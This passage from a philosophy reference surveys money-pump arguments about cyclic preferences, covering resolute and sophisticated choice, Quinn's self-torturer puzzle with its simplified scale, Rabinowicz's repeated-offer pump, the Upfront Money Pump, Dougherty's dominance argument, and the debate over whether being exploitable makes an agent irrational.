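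The uncovered-choice rule also permits three options and gives no reason to pick one over another. The agent must pick one anyway and stay with it, despite preferring another permitted option. With longer cycles, the agent must decide where to stop, as in Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer.

### Does a single choice already expose the fault?

A critic can accept that resolve stops the pump and still think something is wrong with the agent. Gustafsson's 2013 argument about a single choice from all three jobs supports this view. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, explains that if exploitation only makes the fault vivid, ways of avoiding exploitation, such as foresight and McClennen's resolve, are irrelevant to whether the preferences are rational.

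Levy replies that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, namely that Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs of jobs determine what he prefers when all three are available. Gustafsson had answered a similar objection by stipulating that Mr. S. is forced to choose something. But that ensures only that he will choose, not that he will prefer another option to the one he chooses.

John Broome's example of Maurice shows how the two can differ. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would look cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If all three are available, he can happily go to Rome, reasoning that it will look cultured.

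Staying at home after turning down the mountains is arguably a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome, in which case Maurice has no cycle. Levy accepts Broome's answer that if options could always be distinguished this way, no preferences would count as cyclic, so there must be cases where an agent may not rationally care which alternative it turned down. Levy says that even then, the agent may evaluate an option differently when two alternatives are available rather than one. This is the least convincing step in the reply, because if it does not matter whether the agent turned down A or B, it is unclear why it should matter that it turned down both.

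The agent in the example with scores has a simpler reply. Its rule compares options only two at a time, so the agent needs another rule to choose among three, and it could use the uncovered-choice rule. It can then choose B while acknowledging that it would choose A if A and B were the only options. There is no contradiction in this if a preference is a judgment about a choice between only two options, as Rabinowicz holds. But anyone who takes a preference to be a judgment about how good the options are, whatever else is available, will agree with Gustafsson.

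Levy argues only that the single choice fails to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences, not that they are rational. In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper draws the stronger conclusion that a money pump must take place over time. If a cycle can appear only over several choices, McClennen's question of how an agent should connect its choices over time remains relevant.

### Resolve as self-control, and wise choice

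Rabinowicz accepts that resolute agents with benign cycles escape the money pump. He also defends resolute choice against the charge that it changes the problem by adding the option of fixing everything at the start. He writes that a resolute agent, unlike a robot, faces a new choice at each node and could depart from its plan there.

He denies, however, that rationality requires resolve, which he regards as self-control over time. People have it in different degrees, usually more over short periods than over long ones, and can improve it with practice. The rationality of a present decision depends on the person's present beliefs and values. Their ability to control later decisions is only one of the facts to take into account, like their budget or the weather. More self-control would be useful, but a person with little can still make each decision rationally.

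He illustrates this with a married couple who own everything jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Someone sells the wife C for A, then the husband B for C, then the wife A for B, charging a little each time. The couple now has A again and less money. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational trade. They may even have understood the whole scheme and still traded, since neither could control what the other would do. According to Rabinowicz, an agent that cannot control its later choices is in much the same position.

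The comparison with a husband and wife fits Strotz's consumer better than an agent with cyclic preferences. The couple lose money because they disagree, whereas an agent with a cycle has the same preferences at every node. The comparison shows that a series of rational choices can end in a loss when nobody controls the whole series, but it doesn't justify preferences that lead to such losses without any disagreement. McClennen did not regard self-control as optional. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper quotes him as calling weakness of will a "sign of imperfect rationality".

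In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz had already proposed a compromise that he called wise choice. For each plan, the agent asks whether it would carry the plan out if it adopted it. It discards the plans it would abandon and picks an outcome worth choosing from those the remaining plans lead to. Like a sophisticated agent, it predicts its own behaviour. But it allows for the effect adopting a plan may have on that behaviour, and so does not assume separability.

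In the three-offer pump, the result depends on how much self-control the agent has. An agent whose plans do not affect its later choices would not carry out a plan to end with B, because it would trade B for A−. It would not carry out a plan to end with A− either, because it would stop at C. That leaves A and C, and it picks C, as a sophisticated agent does. An agent that can hold to any plan it adopts can end with A, B, C or A−, and is in the same position as McClennen's resolute agent.

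More self-control therefore gives this agent more options but makes its first decision harder. When only A and C are available, its preference for C decides the choice. Once it can rely on itself to keep B, it must choose from the whole cycle, and it can do so rationally only if the cycle is benign.

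## 1990 to 2024: the self-torturer and the problem of when to stop

A resolute agent with a benign cycle must decide which option to aim for. The choice is awkward but manageable with three jobs. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a cycle with 1,001 options.

A person called the self-torturer agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes an electric current through their body. The settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps between them are too small to feel. At the start of each week, the self-torturer may try out and compare different settings before the dial returns to where it was. They may then stay at that setting or move up by one for $10,000. They may never move down.

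Each week, moving up one setting brings money and no increase in pain that they can feel, so they prefer 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and the highest are agonising. As White (2017) explains, someone at 1,000 would return the whole $10 million to turn the device off. So they also prefer 0 to 1,000, which completes the cycle. As with Gustafsson's cups of coffee, small differences don't count for the stronger aim, here avoiding pain, so a weaker aim decides the close comparisons.

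Nobody is exploiting the self-torturer, who knows about all the offers in advance and really gains from each payment. Quinn thought that most people were in a similar position, for instance because they like to eat but also care about their appearance, whereas someone might dismiss the money pump as a trick that few people will ever meet. Quinn also ruled out weakness of will as the explanation, since the self-torturer is able to stop at a reasonable setting.

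### A simplified scale

The following version of the self-torturer case is original to this reference. In it, stopping is final, whereas Quinn's self-torturer can stay at a setting one week and move up the next. The agent prefers moving up by 9 settings or fewer to staying, and prefers staying to moving up by 10 or more. It therefore prefers setting 9 to setting 0, setting 10 to setting 9, and setting 0 to setting 10, so these three settings form a cycle.

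A myopic agent compares each setting only with the next one, always moves up, and ends at 1,000. A sophisticated agent works back from the top:

| Setting | Moving up leads in the end to | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 991 to 999 | 1,000, at most 9 higher | move up |
| 990 | 1,000, which is 10 higher | stop |
| 981 to 989 | 990, at most 9 higher | move up |
| 980 | 990, which is 10 higher | stop |

The pattern repeats every ten settings down to 0. At 0, the agent predicts that if it moves up at all, it will go on to 10. It prefers 0 to 10, so it stays there and earns nothing, although it would prefer any setting from 1 to 9.

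Now suppose the scale runs to 1,004. The stopping points are then 1,004, 994 and so on down to 4, so the agent moves up to 4 and earns $40,000. If the scale ended at 1,009, the agent would stop at 9, and if it ended at 1,010, the agent would stop at 0 again. The extra settings are at the agonising end, where the agent will never go, and they don't change how the low settings compare with each other. They affect the outcome only because backward induction starts at the top. The outcome is just as sensitive to the agent's threshold, which is more exact than any real person's. If the agent also preferred moving up by 10, and disliked only moves of 11 or more, it would stop at 10 on the original scale.

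The sophisticated agent avoids the pain, but it relies on predictions that are harder to trust than those in the three-offer money pump. Its reasoning at 0 assumes that it would choose correctly at 990, yet it could reach 990 only by making 99 mistakes, wrongly moving up at 0, at 10, and at every later stopping point through 980. Rabinowicz suggested that an agent could treat a few past errors as isolated slips, but this is less plausible for 99 errors.

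### Planning where to stop

Quinn's own solution was resolute choice. The self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though they will prefer to go one setting further when they reach it. Quinn recognised that this conflicts with the usual theory of instrumental rationality, under which agents must not pass up something they prefer, all things considered. White describes plan-based answers as the most common approach to the puzzle, but considers them incomplete.

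For every setting, there is another that the self-torturer prefers, so their preferences between pairs of settings do not determine a reasonable stopping point. The same problem arises in shorter cycles.

Theories that tell people to keep to their plans have another gap once the self-torturer reaches the planned setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, imagine someone who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. This person has more money than they would have at 25, feels no different and has ended at an acceptable setting. Such theories seem to imply that going on to 26 was irrational, but it is hard to see what the person did wrong.

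Michael Bratman thinks it is rational to keep to a plan, despite preferring to revise it, if one can reasonably expect to regret revising it and not to regret keeping to it. At 25, the self-torturer can reason that if they abandon this plan, they will have little reason to keep to any other and will continue to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can expect to stop before the end, because the end is plainly unacceptable. They make a similar objection to Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that the self-torturer pick a stopping point at random from a safe region.

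Bratman has a point, however. Someone who goes past 25 only because they prefer 26 to 25 has the same kind of reason to go past 26. To stop without a plan, they need a reason that doesn't come from comparing neighbouring settings.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that anyone at setting 0 could make a wise plan. Trying a setting briefly does not show what it is like to live with that pain, or how much the money would matter to someone who did. Budolfson advises moving up until one can tell that one has passed the best setting, and then stopping. The self-torturer will overshoot slightly and cannot go back, but may have no better way to find the best setting.

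### Is there a best setting?

This advice assumes that some setting is best, and defenders of orthodox theory think there must be one. Each extra $10,000 matters less to someone who is already rich, so at some point it will no longer make up for the extra pain. Suppose that n payments are worth 20√n to the self-torturer and that the pain at setting n subtracts n on the same scale. The total, 20√n − n, rises to a peak of 100 at setting 100, is back to 0 at setting 400, and is far below 0 at setting 1,000. On this view, the self-torturer goes wrong by preferring setting 101 to setting 100. Budolfson compares the reasoning to the way economists find the best level of pollution.

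To explain how a difference in pain that nobody can feel could outweigh $10,000, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed that the self-torturer try the settings many times, in different orders, and describe how each one feels. Settings 0 and 1,000 feel different, so the frequency of some descriptions must change between at least one pair of neighbouring settings. The self-torturer might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. They argued that this is evidence of a difference in pain, so the self-torturer should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting.

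Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how they feel now. They also describe a version of the puzzle with no hidden difference to discover. In this version, each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure however many the smoker has had. A smoker with stable preferences therefore faces the same trade-off every time. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, orthodox theory permits this person to smoke every cigarette or none, but not to smoke a few and then quit, which seems sensible.

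The orthodox answer also has an awkward consequence for single choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman's example is Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 to take one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems permissible for him to accept, however bad his back already is. Budolfson raises a similar problem about someone who starts at the best setting and can take only one more step. On the orthodox theory, this person should refuse $10,000 to avoid pain that they cannot feel. Defenders of the theory can reply that accepting would be only a tiny mistake. In the numerical example, going from 100 to 101 lowers the total by about 0.0025.

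### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman want a theory that allows the self-torturer to take the money in any isolated choice but requires the self-torturer to stop before the last setting when facing the whole series. They base their theory on "vague projects", their term for projects that are not completed at any definite moment.

Writing a book is an example, because the writer must work on it at many moments but could skip any one of them and still finish. Often they would prefer to do something else, such as reading one more newspaper article, and if they always did, they would never write the book. Buying milk on the way home is different. Someone who has passed six of the seven shops on the route must stop at the seventh to get any, whereas a writer never reaches a moment when they must type to finish the book.

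On this account, a vague project such as writing a book requires the writer to do enough work over the whole period. It also permits her to work on the book at many particular moments, even if another activity would be better when that moment is considered alone. So a pattern of behaviour can be irrational even though no single act in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality.

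The self-torturer has two such projects, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. The first permits them to stop, and the second prevents them from stopping too early. They are rational if they stop at a point acceptable for both, whether or not they planned to stop there. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare this to taking a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never determines whether the memo gets done, but people often stop in time without having decided beforehand when to stop. Barry will get only one injection, which doesn't threaten his project of avoiding pain, so he has no permission to refuse the money.

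In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) suspects that the self-torturer's puzzle is a case of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. If vague projects only produce further cases of this paradox, they are a reason to seek a better theory of vagueness, but not to revise the theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's problem rests on the paradox, but Elson argues that their defence fails for the self-torturer and does not extend to most vague projects.

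Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, shares their general approach but questions whether every moment can be free of irrationality. Someone who never finishes a book may be frittering away their life. They are doing this at a given moment, even though it extends beyond that moment, so they could be irrational then although nothing they complete in that moment is faulty.

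Andreou also objects to Tenenbaum's standard that an outcome is acceptable if it is good enough. Suppose the self-torturer finds setting 0 satisfactory but would find setting 20 great. Stopping at 0 then seems irrational, even though that setting is good enough.

### Judging settings as good or terrible

In *Choosing Well*, Andreou (2023) bases a different standard on the distinction between preferences, which compare options with each other, and what she calls categorial appraisals, which place each option in a category such as "good" or "terrible". For every setting there may be another that the self-torturer prefers, but not necessarily one in a higher category. They might regard the low settings as satisfactory, the middle ones as great and the high ones as terrible. Instrumental rationality then requires that their series of choices not leave them in a lower category than they could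 have reached. A bad outcome is acceptable if the only categories available are "bad" and "terrible".

This gives a resolute agent a range to aim for, though not a single setting, but it depends on the categories having vague boundaries. Suppose the boundaries were sharp and the self-torturer never preferred an option to one in a higher category. The category could then never fall as they moved from 0 to 1,000. But because they prefer 0 to 1,000, 0 could not be in a lower category than 1,000, so every setting would have to be in the same category. With vague boundaries, no single step goes from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly only okay. Elson's suspicion about the sorites is therefore relevant to Andreou's account too.

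Categories alone are not enough to deal with money pumps, since an agent may regard both A and A− as great. In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, a chapter of the same book, Andreou therefore excludes A− by adding that an agent must avoid any option that is exactly like another available option except for one disadvantage.

In a reply published in *Philosophia*, *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024), Johanna Thoma accepts that rationality can constrain a whole series of choices, but argues that once Andreou has this constraint, the puzzle gives little reason to add categories. Andreou had written that without them, any setting in the self-torturer's cycle would be as permissible as any other. This is true under Schwartz's earlier rule, which permits every option in such a cycle, but not under the uncovered-choice rule, which Thoma traces to Nicholas Miller's 1980 work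 on voting. Thoma proposes that an agent must not foreseeably end a series of choices with a covered option, even if avoiding one sometimes means choosing against a preference between two options.

On the simplified scale, setting 0 beats every setting from 10 upwards. Any setting from 19 upwards beats only the nine settings just below it and those at least ten above it, and 0 beats all of these too. So 0 covers every setting from 19 to 1,000. Nothing covers the settings from 0 to 18, so the rule permits all of them.

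The rule therefore excludes the agonising settings without using categories, but only if the agent applies it to the whole scale. An agent that has reached 18 and applies the rule afresh to the settings still available may aim for anything up to 36, and by repeating this it can reach 1,000. So, as Thoma argues, the agent avoids the agonising settings in large part because of the constraint over time.

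The rule still permits a wide range of stopping points, including both 0 and 18, although the agent prefers 0 to 18. It also permits the agent to stop at 0 even if it regards 0 as merely satisfactory and 9 as good. Thoma thinks that when the rule and the categories conflict, at least one of the agent's attitudes is probably mistaken. They conflict here, since the agent prefers 0 to 10 and 10 to 9, but this does not show whether the agent should change its categories or its preferences.

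Thoma doubts that either attitude is the ultimate standard. People usually form an overall preference or appraisal from what counts for and against each option, such as its pain and its money, and they can make mistakes in doing so. Someone who somehow preferred A− to A would still be irrational to pay, because A− is worse in one respect and better in none. In the example with scores, the ultimate standard would be the agent's main and weak aims, and its preferences among A, B and C would only summarise them. For the self-torturer, those underlying attitudes rule out paying for nothing, but they determine a stopping point only if they also settle how much pain the money is worth.

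## 2000 to 2020: money pumps that work against foresight

Unlike the self-torturer, the agent in the 1955 money pump faces an exploiter. Schick's reply that an agent with foresight will stop trading in time relies on the fact that, in this story, a refusal ends the series of offers.

Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that sophisticated agents are safe from the money pump. In 1997 he worked out what happens if the exploiter keeps making offers after the agent refuses, and *Money Pump with Foresight* presents the result.

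### An exploiter who repeats each offer

The exploiter makes offers at three stages. At each stage, it offers C if the agent holds A, B if the agent holds C, and A− if the agent holds B. If the agent refuses, the exploiter makes the same offer again at the next stage. The agent knows all this from the start and can keep A by refusing all three times.

Backward induction gives the following choices:

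| Stage | Agent holds | Refusing leads in the end to | Accepting leads in the end to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | C | accept |
| 3 | C | C | B | accept |
| 3 | B | B | A− | accept |
| 2 | A | C | B | accept |
| 2 | C | B | A− | accept |
| 1 | A | B | A− | accept |

No offers follow stage 3, so at that stage the agent always swaps what it holds for something it prefers. If it holds C at stage 2 and refuses B, it will get the same offer at stage 3 and accept. It is therefore choosing between ending with B and ending with A−, and since A− ≻ B, it trades. Refusing at stage 1 would only delay the trades and leave the agent with B, so it accepts that offer too. It ends up accepting all three offers and paying for something it could have kept for free.

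The argument extends to any number of stages. Suppose the agent would accept every offer in the last m stages, whatever it held. At the stage before those, it will make m trades from then on if it refuses and m + 1 if it accepts. Each trade moves it one step along the cycle, so it prefers the option it would end up with by accepting to the one it would end up with by refusing, and it accepts at this stage too. Since it accepts at the last stage, it accepts at every earlier one.

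Rabinowicz's proof assumes that the payments never reverse a preference, however many the agent has already made. The agent in the example meets this condition because its rule depends only on differences between scores, and past payments lower all the scores equally. Over thirty stages it would go round the cycle ten times, lose one point on its main aim and end with (9, 0). It could have had C, at (9, 1), by trading once and then refusing every later offer.

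A benign cycle is no protection here either, since at every node the agent compares only two outcomes.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

An agent that uses backward induction must trust its own rationality even after it has made a mistake. Rabinowicz thought this assumption harmless in a pump as short as the one from 1955. Dougherty pointed out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that this defence does not carry over to repeated offers. An agent that holds A at stage 2 has already refused an offer that it should have accepted, and it must still predict its choice at stage 3.

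Dougherty also doubts that every agent could treat such an error as an isolated slip. Some agents have little confidence to begin with, or have reason to think that one mistake will be followed by others. Two refusals also look more like a habit than a slip, and the agent must predict at the outset what it would do after refusing twice.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted C at stage 1, it would then irrationally refuse B twice and end with C, but that if it refused C, it would choose rationally from then on and end with B. Since B ≻ C, it should refuse. Accepting would be a mistake, and the only irrational choices the agent predicts would follow that mistake, so its expectations are consistent. The agent ends with B, which is a poor result given that it began with A, but it has not paid for anything.

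### The Upfront Money Pump

The objection loses its force when each move that backward induction prescribes ends the problem at once, since the agent then never has to rely on what it would do after a mistake. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) came close to such a money pump. The agent holds A and can swap it for B, then B for C, and then C for A+, which is A with a small bonus. Any refusal ends the series. The agent would refuse the last offer, because C ≻ A+. It would therefore refuse the second offer and keep B, so it refuses the first and keeps A. It could have had A+ by accepting every offer.

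However, nobody has taken anything from this agent, and even people with perfectly sensible preferences sometimes cannot avoid passing up a sure gain. As *Money-Pump Arguments* explains, someone might receive an endless series of offers of ever larger sums and lose money if they never stop accepting, but whenever they stop, they could have had more by accepting another offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, replaced the bonus at the end with a payment at the beginning. In their Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A and gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. The first offer is to pay a small amount to keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. An agent that refuses all three keeps A for free.

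| Node | Offer | Refusing leads in the end to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | accept, since C ≻ A |
| 2 | B | C | accept, since B ≻ C |
| 1 | A− | B | accept, since A− ≻ B |

The sophisticated agent pays at once. Like the precommitment Strotz described, the payment keeps the agent from reaching a node where it would choose B.

The prescribed choice at each node is to accept, which leaves no later choices to predict. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore defend the result with a weaker assumption than backward induction usually needs. Their proof, which is by contradiction, assumes only that the agent remains rational, and continues to trust its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without making a mistake.

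Suppose that refusing A− at node 1 is rational. Then the agent can reach node 2 without a mistake, so it is still rational there. If refusing B at node 2 were also rational, the agent could reach node 3 without a mistake, and there it would take C. At node 2 it would foresee this and treat refusing B as choosing C. Since B ≻ C, refusing B would then be irrational, so the agent must take B at node 2. At node 1 it foresees this and treats refusing A− as choosing B. Since A− ≻ B, refusing A− is irrational, which contradicts the starting assumption.

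This leaves the possibility that accepting A− is also irrational, which would leave the agent with no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that one can consistently suppose that accepting is rational. Accepting is clearly rational if the agent expects to end with B otherwise.

No such proof works for repeated offers. If refusing the first offer in that pump is rational, one can show that the agent will end with B. To reach a contradiction, one must also show that accepting it would have led to A−. But accepting might have been a mistake, and the weaker assumption does not cover choices made after a mistake. The agent might then have stayed with C, as in Gustafsson's example.

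The Upfront Money Pump also works on longer cycles. Suppose X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁ and the agent holds X₁. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep X₁ for a small payment. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers X₂, then X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, until the agent accepts. The agent would accept Xₙ at the last node, so it would accept each earlier offer rather than wait for the next, and it therefore pays at the first node.

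The payment can be large, as in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Ruinous Upfront Money Pump. The last possible offer is C for one cent. The offer before that is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and the prices keep rising by a cent at each step back to an opening offer of A for $1,000,000.02. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that the agent keeps its cyclic preferences when the preferred option costs only a cent more than the other, however much both cost. So at every node the agent prefers the current offer to the one it would accept next if it declined. It therefore accepts the opening offer and pays more than a million dollars for what it already had.

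The agent in the example with scores can be exploited in the same way. Suppose there are thirty offers, and the price on the main score rises by 0.1 with each step back from the last offer. The agent accepts the first offer, A for 3 points, and ends with (7, 0). The second-to-last offer would have been B for 0.2, which scores (7.8, 2), so the agent ends up worse off by both of the standards on which its preferences are based.

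### Dominance instead of prediction

Dougherty had tried to avoid backward induction altogether. In his "deluxe" money pump, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. Mr Whippee offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and then a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. He makes each offer regardless of whether she accepts the others. If she accepts all three, she again has a pint of each, but less money.

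Jones can work out what to do about the first trade without predicting her later choices:

| Later trades | If she accepts the first | If she refuses the first |
|---|---|---|
| accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| accepts only the second | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| accepts only the third | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
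| refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting gives Jones one more pint of strawberry in exchange for a pint of vanilla and some money, and she prefers that. Accepting is therefore dominant, meaning it is better whatever she does later. The same reasoning applies to the other two trades. Jones can see that she will lose money overall, but she still has no reason to refuse any of the trades.

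This argument does not depend on trusting one's future rationality, but Dougherty admits that it applies to fewer agents. It requires goods that come in units, and preferences between flavours that stay the same however much ice cream Jones has. An agent that adds up the scores of everything it holds and compares the totals by the rule in the example would qualify, because the rule depends only on differences. But the argument does not apply to jobs, which people usually hold one at a time, or to someone whose preferences between single pints form a cycle but who ranks larger collections consistently.

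A further assumption is that accepting or refusing one trade does not affect whether Jones accepts the others. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the rest, and accepting it would cause her to accept the rest, she should compare accepting every trade with refusing every trade. Both leave her with one pint of each flavour, but refusing costs nothing.

Dougherty thinks it is enough that an agent's choices do not change her preferences and that she chooses only on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that one choice might still make her less rational later. She might perversely refuse a trade because she prefers to accept it. A more ordinary exception is an agent who has resolved to refuse every trade, since she may refuse the first one to carry out that resolution.

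### What it takes to avoid paying

John Cantwell proposed a money pump in which the agent first picks one of three further choices: between A− and B, between B− and C, or between C− and A, where the minus sign marks a small payment. It would take the option with the payment each time, so whichever route it picks, it pays for something it could have had for free by another route. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not count this as exploitation, because an agent that started with A might end with C−, which it prefers to A, and the supposed exploiter might have to give up something valuable to collect the payment. On their account, an exploited agent pays for what it already had, and the exploiter gives up nothing.

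In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they called maximal opportunism. They showed that behaviour can meet both conditions without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. They needed two further conditions to conclude that an agent's choices fit a single ordering and obey the sure-thing principle (a close relative of independence).

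In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) defended a way for an agent with cyclic preferences to avoid payment, which he called self-regulation. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a self-regulating agent as one that, wherever it can, avoids any move that might lead through otherwise permissible choices to an outcome it would not have chosen from the whole set. In the Upfront Money Pump, such an agent refuses to pay because the uncovered-choice rule excludes A− from a choice among A, B, C and A−. If it then follows its preferences, it takes B at node 2.

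Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too. It knows that it will take B if it refuses A−, it prefers A− to B, and it refuses anyway. Ahmed replies that, even if this is irrational, the agent has escaped exploitation. Gustafsson considers that beside the point, because he wants to know whether cyclic preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggests that an agent should take its later choices as given and then pick a move whose outcome it would have chosen from the whole set. Gustafsson answers that this restates self-regulation. But it is hard to see how either side could avoid this circle, since someone who compares only the outcomes that the agent will actually reach will condemn the refusal, and someone who considers the whole set will approve of it.

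Self-regulation has another weakness, which does not depend on this dispute. The rule forbids a bad outcome only if the agent can avoid it, and Gustafsson constructs a pump in which every first move leads to an outcome that the agent would not have chosen. With the scores from the example, it uses three gambles that depend on the same chance event:

| Gamble | First result (1/3) | Second result (1/3) | Third result (1/3) | Average scores |
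|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C | (9, 1) |
| G− | A less 0.1 | B less 0.1 | C less 0.1 | (8.9, 1) |
| H | C less 0.2 | A less 0.2 | B less 0.2 | (8.8, 1) |

The agent holds G. Before the event, it prefers G to G− and G− to H, because all three give equal chances of A, B and C, and only the payments differ. After the event, it would prefer H whatever the result. It would pay 0.2 to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B.

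Before the event, the exploiter offers to swap G for G−. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer after the event to swap G's outcome for the one H would have produced, and the agent will accept. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing H. The agent would choose neither G− nor H if it could have G, so self-regulation forbids neither. It prefers G− to H, so it pays, although it could have kept G for free by refusing both offers. That would have required it to refuse the second trade even though it would want that trade once it knew the result.

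### From exploitable to irrational

An exploitable agent is not necessarily irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's joint paper leaves open whether exploitability is a sign of irrationality, and the two disagree about this in their separate work.

Rabinowicz holds that we can assess a person's preferences and beliefs either by how well the person does by having them or by whether the person has good grounds for them. If someone has good grounds for cyclic preferences because they compare options in several respects, the preferences may not be irrational just because others can exploit that person.

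He supports this with a case about belief. Suppose you have reason to expect that someone will brainwash you and make you too sceptical about some hypothesis. There is a one in five chance that you will come to give the hypothesis a probability of 1/2. You now think that, if this happens, the real probability will be 3/4. A bookmaker who knows no more than you do can offer three bets:

| Bet | When | Terms | Why it seems fair |
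|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | now | costs 1, pays 5 if your probability falls to 1/2 | 1/5 × 5 = 1 |
| 2 | now | costs 15, pays 20 if the hypothesis is true; refunded if your probability does not fall to 1/2 | 3/4 × 20 = 15 |
| 3 | later, only if your probability has fallen to 1/2 | you receive 10 and pay 20 if the hypothesis is true | 1/2 × 20 = 10 |

You lose 1 whether or not your probability falls to 1/2. If it does not, you lose the 1 you staked on the first bet and get your 15 back. If it does, you gain 4 on the first bet but lose 5 by selling a bet for 10 that you bought for 15.

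Foresight does not help if the bookmaker will offer the third bet whatever you do now. You know that you will accept it if your probability falls to 1/2. By your present beliefs, this gives you a one in five chance of losing 5, an average loss of 1, and refusing the first two bets would not change that average. If the bookmaker adds a tiny reward for accepting each bet, you do better on average by taking them all, even though this guarantees a loss. Brian Skyrms had already made the same point about persistent bookmakers in 1993.

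Your present beliefs are nevertheless reasonable. It would be foolish to trust a probability that you expect to come from brainwashing, and a bookmaker's ability to profit from your distrust does not make it less justified. Rabinowicz concludes that being exploitable over time does not, by itself, prove that someone is irrational.

Rabinowicz acknowledges a weak point in the comparison. The person who expects brainwashing loses money because of a change they regard as corrupting their judgment, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences expects no such change and has no reason to distrust its later preferences. The brainwashing case therefore shows that not every exploitable agent is irrational, but leaves open whether agents with cyclic preferences are irrational.

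Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He had argued in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* (1997) that rational pairwise preferences can form a cycle. His character George has such preferences and is reasonable and well informed enough to use backward induction. Backward induction protects George from the 1955 pump, but it is also the reason Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers ruins him. George would be safe if he were capable of resolute choice, but Sobel regards the lack of that capacity as a misfortune, not a fault.

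In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that paying for A− at the first node of the Upfront Money Pump seems rational for an agent with those preferences. The agent cannot now make its later choices, so it cannot ensure that it keeps A. But this is because its cyclic preferences would later lead it to swap A for B or C. Gustafsson therefore directs the argument at the preferences rather than the first choice. In the brainwashing case, one can blame the brainwasher, but here one can blame only the preferences and the way the agent chooses.

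Brian Hedden compares an exploited agent to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Nobody concludes that the players are irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the players wanting different things. The agent at node 1 and the agent at node 3 want the same things, and the later one knows what the earlier one did, so they should be able to coordinate.

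This strengthens the case against the agent, but it does not settle whether its preferences or its way of choosing is at fault. If two people wanted the same things and still failed to coordinate, we might well suspect the way they chose. Sobel blames neither the agent's preferences nor its way of choosing, because he thinks a person may be unable to choose differently.

Gustafsson also has to connect the money pump to ordinary life, since few people will ever meet such an exploiter. He assumes that there is no "rational luck", which means that if certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Richard Pettigrew objects that the agent may think a money pump very unlikely, and Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may sometimes have good effects. Given Gustafsson's assumption, neither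 point matters, and he does not claim that avoiding cycles is useful.

Johanna Thoma raised a more serious difficulty in 2020. She distinguished two standards for an agent's success. Under the first, the agent should aim at each moment for the best of what is still open to it. Under the second, it should do well by its preferences over what was open at the start. Backward induction fits the first standard, but the complaint that the agent could have kept A for free seems to rely on the second. She argued that neither standard can support a money-pump argument that uses both backward induction and the assumption that plans can be judged as though the agent could choose their outcomes directly. Gustafsson replies that his own argument uses a weaker assumption about plans, and that an agent can accept both standards. The two never conflict for someone whose preferences fit expected utility theory,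 so he takes any conflict as evidence against the preferences.

That reply should persuade anyone who already accepts both standards. An agent that accepts only the first will pay for A− and see nothing wrong, because it could never count on keeping A. A resolute agent that accepts only the second will refuse A− and carry out its plan.

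## Experiments on whether people follow their plans

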